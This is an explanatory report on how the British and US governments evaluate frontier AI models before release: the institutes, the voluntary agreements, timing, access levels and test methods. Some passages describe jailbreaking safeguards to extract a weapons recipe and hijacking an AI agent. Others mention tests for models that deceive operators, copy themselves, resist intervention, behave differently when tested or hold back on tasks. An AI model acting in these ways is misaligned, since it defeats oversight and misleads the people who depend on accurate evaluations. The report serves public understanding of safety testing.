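# Government pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI models: how it is organised and how long it takes

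## What is a government pre-deployment evaluation, and who does it?

A government pre-deployment evaluation is a public body's test of an AI model before the developer releases it to the public. These evaluations cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable when they are made, such as the newest ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The practice dates from 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an institute to do this work. In both countries developers take part under voluntary agreements, and no national statute requires them to wait for an evaluator's approval.

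### Where it falls between training and release

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Throughout training, it saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. Once a checkpoint looks close to final, the developer's staff test it for usefulness and danger, outside testers may get access, engineers adjust the safeguards, and managers decide whether and how to release it. Government evaluators usually get involved at this stage. Training and adjustment may continue while they work, so the checkpoint they test can differ from the model the public gets.

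Governments also test models that have already been released. NIST, the US standards institute, lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Such a test can inform buyers and officials, but it comes too late to change the release.

Developers test their own models for many of the same things, with better access. A company knows how it trained its model, whereas researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are not given that information, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The case for an outside check is that the company also has a product to sell. In AISI's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology complained that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, to no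 common standard, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

Private evaluators are outsiders too, but many of them work for the developers. Gray Swan (2026), a security company in Pittsburgh, says in its announcement of a public hazard tracker that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control over them, "unlike" the private evaluations it conducts for AI companies. Developers can limit a private firm's access or stop using its services, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The boundary has become less clear since the White House brought developers into a voluntary accord in September 2026. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked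 in the Associated Press report what role remains for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. Developers can also refuse a government body that depends on voluntary access, so its advantage over a private firm is mostly that developers don't pay it and that it has links to the security services.

### What governments test for, and why they take part

Evaluators test whether a model has a dangerous capability and whether its safeguards keep a member of the public from using it. To test for the capability, they may ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version in which the developer has removed or weakened refusals and filters. They also work on elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, software tools and computing budget that draw out the model's best performance, because weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless.

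Cyber capability currently gets the most public attention. AISI builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. One exercise is a 32-step attack that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved a harder exercise, Zero Energy, the first time AISI used it. The model took just over five hours, with no human help and no safeguards restricting it. AISI called the result a lower bound on the model's capability. But the network had no human defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

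For chemical and biological weapons, evaluators test whether a model gives real help to someone who lacks the expertise. The New York Times watched AISI staff test a chatbot's safeguards by asking it for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot refused, but it eventually produced a recipe after the staff used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. When evaluators find such a fault, they tell the company, which tries to fix it.

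Autonomy tests check for abilities that would make a system hard to control, such as deceiving its operators, copying itself or adapting when people try to intervene. AISI also studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which would undermine the other results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's 2023 plan added harms to society, including biased outputs and effects on democracy. In the US, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives a shorter list of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

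Governments give several reasons for evaluating models themselves. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. To grade a model's answer about weapons, for example, an examiner must know which details are correct and which of them an attacker could not find elsewhere, and a government may keep those details secret. This argument applies to only part of the work. Testing a model on a simulated company network requires no state secrets, and the US civilian centre leads only unclassified evaluations, with the intelligence agencies as partners. For unclassified work, the better reason is the department's other one, that someone free of commercial pressure should check the models. Governments also want early warning so that they can prepare their defences before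 a capability spreads.

These evaluations do not certify that a model is safe. AISI said in its founding paper that it would not declare any system "safe" and was not responsible for release decisions.

### The bodies that do the testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (**AISI**) began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to its website. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, and the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until summer 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved that department, as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* describes. AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. It gets access to models before launch, but it is not a regulator and cannot demand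 a model or block a release.

**CAISI** is the US government's civilian AI testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It has had three names, and this report uses the abbreviation of the second throughout. NIST founded it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following a directive from President Biden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute survived President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay within NIST and serve as the industry's main point of contact for testing. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation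 and Standards for Super Intelligence, officially abbreviated CAISSI. This name followed an order of 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The AI Safety Institute's powers changed little when it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. "We're not going to regulate it," Lutnick said of AI in May 2025, as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Three bills before Congress would go much further by giving a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,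 Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Who CAISI answers to has become less certain. In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on testing, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by Hindustan Times. In October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, as summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials more generally had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

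That last account comes from two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions. The Information had cited a serving White House official, so the two reports support each other on the direction of the change. Neither describes a legal transfer, and CAISI formally remains in the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. Some publishing has continued, with NIST issuing guidance on incidents in training and evaluation under the centre's new name.

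**The National Security Agency (NSA)**, created by President Truman in 1952, is the part of the Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave it a part in designating "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director said it wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. The NSA does not regulate AI developers, and the testing programme is formally voluntary, but it is harder to judge how voluntary it is in practice. The White House finalised the programme's rules in August and had not released them a month later, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News,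 2026), and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) already calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

**The EU AI Office** has a firmer legal basis. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it in early 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The EU's 2024 AI Act allows the Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines. The Office does this work on the Commission's behalf. But the Act does not have a general requirement that frontier models pass a test by the Office before release, and it leaves routine testing to developers.

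Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to the British one, according to The New York Times.

### Four measures of time

"How long did the review take?" can mean any of four lengths of time. Suppose a developer opens talks with a government institute on 12 January and signs an evaluation agreement, the written arrangement for access, on 12 April. On 1 June it has a near-final model and starts a month of its own safety tests. The institute's staff use the model from 5 to 25 June. The developer releases the model on 1 July, as planned, and the institute publishes a report on 25 July.

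| Measure | Starts | Ends | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation time | First talks | Signed agreement | 90 days |
| Access window | Evaluators can first use the unreleased model | Their pre-release access ends | 20 days |
| Added delay | Date on which the developer would have released without the review | Actual release | 0 days |
| Reporting lag | End of testing | Published report | 30 days |

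The process takes 194 days from first talks to published report, but only the 20-day access window could hold up the release. It causes no delay because it fits within the month the developer needed for its own tests.

Small changes to the dates alter that. Suppose the institute gets the model only on 21 June and the developer waits for it to finish. The window is still 20 days, but it closes on 11 July and the added delay is 10 days. If access begins only after the developer has completed its own work, on 1 July, all 20 days become delay. Or suppose that the evaluators finish on 25 June as planned but find a flaw that takes 13 days to repair. Release then slips to 8 July, a delay of 7 days. For a developer that waits for the results, the rule is:

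added delay = max(0, end of evaluation + time for repairs − release date without the review)

The last term is difficult to establish because no event marks that date and developers seldom publish it. A company that expects a review may also allow time for it in the original schedule, so even a launch that is on time can include some delay. The access window and release date are therefore not enough to work out how long a review delayed a launch.

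Published figures often measure other lengths of time. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, The New York Times reported. Those six days are counted from the announcement, so they don't measure the reporting lag, which starts when testing ends. The five hours that GPT-6.2 Astra spent on Zero Energy are the running time of a single test, which AISI had taken five months to build.

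## What do the agreements between governments and developers say?

Governments usually test unreleased models under a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. The British government has published several of its memoranda with developers in full, but they contain little about testing. The US agreements deal with testing more directly, but only official summaries of them are public.

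### The Bletchley commitments

The earliest promise came in June 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced at London Tech Week that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). The phrase left open whether access would come before release, since priority access could also begin on launch day.

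At the Bletchley Park summit that November, world leaders discussed testing with ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and the three that Sunak had named. The outcome was a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), rather than a contract signed by the companies. In it, governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place before and after release, and developers accepted a responsibility to test their own models. The statement does not oblige companies to hand their models to anyone, although a UK government press release described it as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies.

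Under the statement, governments were also to ensure that models "developed within their countries" were evaluated, while remaining responsible for protecting their own citizens from models developed elsewhere. Most of the ten companies are American, so the statement gave Britain a weaker claim to early access than Sunak's announcement had suggested.

A 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how loose the promises were. Google released the model that March without first giving AISI access, as TIME magazine later confirmed. Google told TIME that it did share the model with AISI, but it may have done so after launch. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups worried Google DeepMind was failing to meet its public commitments by releasing models in a new way. If a developer can make a model widely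 available without calling it a release, a promise of access "before release" has little force.

### The signed agreements

| Parties | Date | What it provides on testing | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Announced 29 August 2024, later renegotiated | Access to "major new models" before and after release | Summary |
| UK with Anthropic | Signed 13 February 2025 | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and risks | Full text |
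| UK with OpenAI | Published 21 July 2025 | Possible expansion of an existing partnership with AISI | Full text |
| UK with Google DeepMind | Published 11 December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for AISI to frontier models | Full text |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Announced 5 May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release | Summary |

The first US agreements were two memoranda of understanding (MOUs), one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. They covered access to models and joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration kept the agreements but revised their terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the changes to directives from the Commerce Secretary and to the administration's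 AI Action Plan. A government spokesperson confirmed that both partnerships are now based on "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Officials did not say which clauses had changed.

The UK government's memoranda with developers mostly cover subjects other than pre-deployment evaluation. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concentrates on public services, science and the economy, and its one passage on AISI provides for AISI and Anthropic to "continue their research collaboration". The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) provides that the work "may include" expanding an existing partnership with AISI. Only the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has an explicit term on access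 to models. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) presents that agreement as an effort to strengthen the country's AI capabilities.

The memoranda cannot be the whole basis for AISI's testing. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says AISI had already worked with the company on testing for two years when it signed. The detailed arrangements with developers are not in the memoranda, and are presumably in other documents or in working practice. Microsoft has an agreement with AISI specifically on testing and evaluation, announced alongside its US agreement, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

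None of these announcements gives the date talks began, so the length of the negotiations is unknown. NIST founded CAISI in November 2023, so the talks with OpenAI and Anthropic took at most about ten months if they began after that. The renegotiation also took at most about ten months if it began only when the AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025. Both figures are inferred from dates, and the real times may have been much shorter.

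Meta was slower than its rivals to sign an agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that every major US frontier developer now took part, but its count of five companies left out Meta. Seven weeks later, Kuo (2026) reported in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* that Meta was still in "tense negotiations" with the Commerce Department. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, described the talks more mildly, saying the company was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon.

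*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026: Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The accord is a separate set of voluntary commitments, so Meta's signature does not show that it has an evaluation agreement with CAISI. Microsoft has such an agreement but did not sign the accord.

### Which models, and when access begins

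The US summaries refer in 2024 to "major new models" and in 2026 to models that are not yet publicly available. The DeepMind memorandum applies to the company's "frontier models". No published definition specifies which models these terms cover. A developer might reasonably leave a small update out of evaluation, but updates can add up to a large change in capability. The published terms also don't specify whether a launch to a few approved customers, such as Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1, counts as a release.

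No official account of the agreements specifies how many days of access governments get before launch. "Prior to" release could mean a month or a few hours before, and the DeepMind memorandum does not define "priority". Executive Order 14409 later introduced a separate voluntary window of up to 30 days, but the summaries of the agreements contain no equivalent.

The number of completed evaluations also gives little information about timing. NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40, some on models that were still unreleased. The total appears to include tests of models already on the market, not only pre-deployment evaluations.

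### How much of the model evaluators can reach

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, according to how much of the model's internal workings an evaluator can see. The table uses these definitions.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What they gain | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
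| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | They can find dangerous abilities and ways past the safeguards | Misuse of what the model produces |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise measurements | An evaluator could work out the model's size and design |
| White-box | Inspect all the internal calculations and train the model further | The best chance of finding hidden abilities | Tampering with the model, or theft of it |

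The most sensitive asset is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer. White-box work does not always require handing over the weights, because a developer can keep them on its own servers and let evaluators run some of the deeper tests through a controlled connection.

Evaluators can use a model with reduced safeguards to test abilities that refusals would hide, but they may still have no access to its internals. The risk to the developer is that a dishonest evaluator could use it to carry out a real attack.

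According to NIST's summary, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This doesn't establish whether the agreements entitle CAISI to such models or whether each company decides case by case.

None of the published terms mention access to a model's weights or to its internal reasoning, the step-by-step text that many models produce before they answer. This text can show whether a model failed a task because it was unable to do it or because it held back. AISI and Google DeepMind have a separate research memorandum that includes joint work on monitoring such reasoning, but AISI's announcement contains no commitment to give the institute access to the reasoning of every unreleased model.

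This gap makes test results harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with shallow access are more likely to miss a dangerous capability. They suggest black-box access for a minor update and white-box access when a model is a leap in capability or when the release decision depends on the result. A reader who learns only that a government "tested" a model cannot tell which kind of access the evaluators had.

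### Secrecy, other agencies and publication

A developer that opens an unreleased model to outsiders puts trade secrets at risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works with several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This concern applies to AISI and CAISI, which both test models from competing developers. The usual protections are non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of what each evaluator did.

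*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model and access that continues after it should have ended. It recommends contractual as well as technical protections. The study covers private evaluators and had support from Google, so it indicates what developers worry about but not what they have agreed with governments.

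Neither the US summaries nor the British memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain a clause on who owns the test methods and results. The DeepMind memorandum has rules for personal data, but these don't cover trade secrets. All three British memoranda allow separate binding agreements, so a non-disclosure agreement could exist alongside each one, but whether any does is not public.

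The 2026 US agreements also support testing in classified settings, which the 2024 announcement did not mention. The summary does not say where these tests take place or whether the developer receives the results. A developer that does not see the results would have difficulty fixing any faults found.

Evaluators from other parts of the US government may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes to deal with national security concerns about AI. The summary does not list the agencies or explain what they may do with the findings, for example whether an intelligence agency may use a weakness in a model for its own purposes.

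Governments can also share findings with each other. The US and UK governments agreed to work together on AI safety in a memorandum of 1 April 2024, which the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises. That August, CAISI planned to collaborate closely with AISI in giving feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two institutes later worked together on both companies' systems. The US press release of May 2026 does not mention Britain. This omission is weak evidence that the cooperation has ended, but it leaves developers' current rights over such sharing unclear.

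The public terms also don't show who controls publication. A developer might have the right to check a report for trade secrets, delay it or stop it altogether. The research memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, but these are research papers and need not include a judgement on a new model. Governments may also prevent publication. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

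No published clause assigns liability if an evaluator leaks a model, if a model damages someone's computers during a test, or if a model that evaluators judged harmless later causes harm. The DeepMind memorandum creates no financial commitments and runs for 36 months from the last signature, with no notice period for leaving early. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda with Britain have no end date. The US summaries give no duration or withdrawal procedure.

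### What force the agreements have

The British memoranda are explicitly voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind could decline to provide its next model without breaching a contract. Its memorandum also rules out any advantage or disadvantage in government purchasing, so ministers could not openly reward access with contracts.

It is a little less certain whether the US agreements are legally binding. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the first two as "non-legally binding", but NIST's announcement did not. The agreements are titled "memorandum of understanding", but a document with that title can include binding clauses. Most likely, the promise of access is voluntary and some supporting terms, such as confidentiality, may be enforceable, though only the texts could confirm this.

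The published terms do not give AISI or CAISI the power to demand a model or block its release. They also do not require developers to wait for the evaluators' results or fix the faults the evaluators find. The US summary refers only to "voluntary product improvements".

Governments may also have powers beyond these agreements. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by blocking access for everyone. Anthropic had an evaluation agreement with CAISI at the time, which neither gave the government the power to issue the order nor protected Anthropic from it.

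### Why developers sign

When developers comment on the agreements, they most often mention the government's expertise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the US institute's "wide expertise" when his company signed in 2024 (FedScoop, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said CAISI's national security knowledge complements the company's own tests (NewsGhana, *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*). Google declined to comment on its agreement.

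Companies also want to hear about faults before attackers find them. Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, gave this as their reason for cooperating with the institute (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). There is some evidence that they benefit in this way. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that both companies described concrete security improvements that followed from work by CAISI and AISI. The companies and the institutes all have an interest in presenting the work as a success, but repaired faults are a more tangible benefit than general statements about trust.

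Goodwill is harder to document. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that officials who come to depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company in policy. But in Anthropic's case, good relations with one part of the government evidently did not carry over to another. The company renegotiated its agreement with CAISI even though the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026, after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

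Developers may also sign to avoid something stricter. Hersey's comment of September 2025 interprets their enthusiasm for voluntary testing as part of an effort to avoid strict US and British rules. The timing of the 2026 agreements only weakly supports this. CAISI announced them one day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory reviews, but agreements with three companies must already have been under negotiation. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a related reason in 2024, writing that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level" (quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). A company that expects someone to check its models may well prefer one federal body to many state regulators.

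### Criticism of the voluntary approach

Critics object to how much the developers control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports in *Safety first?* that many evaluators think current methods serve companies better than they serve the public or regulators. It also argues that outsiders who don't know what is in a model's training data will struggle to rule out unforeseen dangers. A legal right of access could address this complaint, but publishing the current agreements would only reveal the limits on access.

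The argument for voluntary agreements is that they get evaluators sensitive material quickly. Developers already provide models with reduced safeguards without a law requiring it, and NIST says that officials drafted the US agreements to be flexible as AI advances. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations" and gives helping developers secure their systems as one of its two purposes. A company that feared punishment might share less. This argument is plausible for the tests themselves, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know how long an agreement lasts or whether a developer can veto a report. Governments could publish those terms without exposing trade secrets.

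The right to withdraw is the more serious weakness, because a developer can use it for the model that most needs testing. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026 after giving it earlier models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might withhold new models. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

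## What happens during an evaluation, from first contact to report?

An evaluation starts when a developer tells a government institute that a new model is coming, and it may end with a published report. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024 after about a year of testing, is the fullest public description of the steps in between. Late that year, CAISI and AISI published joint technical reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI described part of its procedure as a pilot, so some details have probably changed since.

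### Before the model arrives

The developer has to contact AISI first, because outsiders seldom know when a model is nearly ready. AISI then decides whether to evaluate it. In 2024 it focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and the computing power used in training was one way to identify them. AISI acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky models.

The evaluators choose which risks to test for. AISI's staff start with a route to harm, such as a novice trying to break into a company's network, and work out which model abilities would help that person. The test prompts should read as if a novice wrote them. Evaluators can easily choose too narrow a set of tasks. AISI found that a model's performance varied greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind does not rule out danger from another.

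AISI has little time once the model arrives, especially if the developer is about to launch it, so it prepares its tests in advance. It also drafts a report setting out the methods, the scoring and the kinds of conclusion it expects to draw, a practice scientists call preregistration. AISI then has only the final prompts and software settings to work out on the model itself.

A late checkpoint can still leave less time for testing. To reduce this problem, AISI considered doing most of the testing on a "proxy", a similar model that is available earlier. But nobody had established how similar the two models must be for the results to carry over.

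The early results determine how deep the testing goes. Under AISI's 2024 plan, staff would start with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these showed a worrying increase in capability, staff would do one to two weeks of manual testing. A large jump would call for several weeks of testing by outside experts and perhaps a study of how much the model helps human participants. AISI called these tiers its "ideal end state", so the durations are planned and not a record of actual reviews. The plan relies heavily on the automated tests, because a model they wrongly clear would not get the longer ones.

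### Getting access

The developer decides which versions of the model to provide. UK AISI asked for both the version the public would get and one with reduced safeguards. It also wanted to switch individual safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the company's testers. Those testers know which prompts work well, and their internal results can help evaluators check that a test is working properly.

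To protect developers' secrets, AISI gives each main developer and each pre-deployment exercise its own code name, and it restricts material to staff on a named list. AISI also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests. A company with a record of the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, and that model's scores on them would then mean little.

Technical problems with access can limit what evaluators learn. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was already available to the public. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They had to estimate its overall cyber capability from a single set of 41 tasks, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

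### From trial run to full results

The evaluators first try their tests on practice tasks. For the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as CAISI and AISI were then called, read the practice results by hand to find faults that might be holding the model back. They corrected the prompts and test environments before running the full set. Practice tasks have to be separate from the scored tasks, because tuning prompts on the scored tasks would inflate the result.

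Many of the tests use the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The evaluators' software sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The software carries out the command in an isolated environment and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model succeeds or reaches a limit. In a typical cyber task, the model must find a string of characters hidden on a target computer.

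The evaluators also decide how many attempts to allow the model on each task. For the cyber tasks, both institutes reported "Pass@10", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits tasks where an attacker can easily see whether an attempt has failed and try again. It also gives much higher scores than a single attempt would. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

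Automatic grading lets evaluators run many tests quickly, but it introduces errors. In the Sonnet evaluation, the agent sometimes found the hidden string but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. AISI's staff found these cases and counted them as correct. Checking only the final answer can also miss serious mistakes along the way, as the researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press. An agent might book the correct flight but do something harmful in the process.

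Reading the full record of an agent's actions takes longer but reveals more. For the o1 evaluation, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had specialists from the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA read these records and judge how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, is less uniform. UK AISI's experts either work through the steps of a fixed scenario, such as a particular crime, or pursue a broad goal and see how far they get with the model's help. This takes so much staff time that they usually test each scenario only once, so one lucky or unlucky conversation can affect the result. In the Sonnet evaluation, the experts also gave the model hints, or stepped in when it got stuck, to find the least help it needed to finish a task. A fully automated test would miss the danger that a real attacker could help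 the model in the same way.

Evaluators test safeguards by trying to bypass them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Ideally they test the safeguards that the released model will have, but the developer may still be working on these. For example, the version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the protections planned for release.

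### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. CAISI and AISI had access to each model for a limited period before its launch. Each institute ran its own tests of biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development, and they helped each other interpret the results. For Sonnet, they also tested the safeguards.

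To find out what was new about each model, the institutes gave the same tasks to models that were already public. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and they compared o1 with all four of those models. The table shows the main scores from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

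| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" cyber tasks (AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

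The machine-learning score is an average on a scale where 0% means no improvement and 100% means the largest improvement humans had achieved. The other rows show success rates. "Apprentice" tasks require the skills of someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

Many of the differences between models are too small to mean much. o1 scored 45% on the hacking challenges, with a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points, so a different set of 40 challenges could easily have changed its 10-point lead. The results on individual challenges are more informative. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three others, all in cryptography.

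Scores from the two evaluations are also hard to compare. The upgraded Sonnet solved 36% of 14 apprentice tasks (about five) in the first technical report and 46% of 13 (about six) in the second. The institutes also published two different scores for o1 on these tasks. The summary in their technical report gives 46%, but its results section and the NIST web page give 36%.

In biology, CAISI found that Sonnet did worse than human experts on three of five sets of questions and about as well on a fourth, which involved reading tables. With software tools, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models. AISI also tested biology, one of the most dangerous subjects, but did not publish its findings.

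In the o1 evaluation, staff received an early version of the model that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They changed their software to help it recover from errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks, made more corrections and repeated the full run. US AISI and UK AISI still warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. AISI said time constraints and other limitations prevented it from assessing the upper limit of o1's cyber capability.

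Other choices affected the scores. In the first evaluation, the institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. In both evaluations, they spent far less on each task than a human would cost, so a user with a bigger budget might get better results from the models.

### Preliminary findings, repairs and retests

In 2024 the institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before each release. The developer then decides what to fix. The joint reports don't record any fixes, but the companies described some from their work with CAISI and AISI in 2025. Whittaker summarises these accounts for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

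CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker control the agent remotely during a session and impersonate the user. Its demonstration attack combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, but Whittaker does not say how long CAISI took to find the weaknesses or whether the product had already launched.

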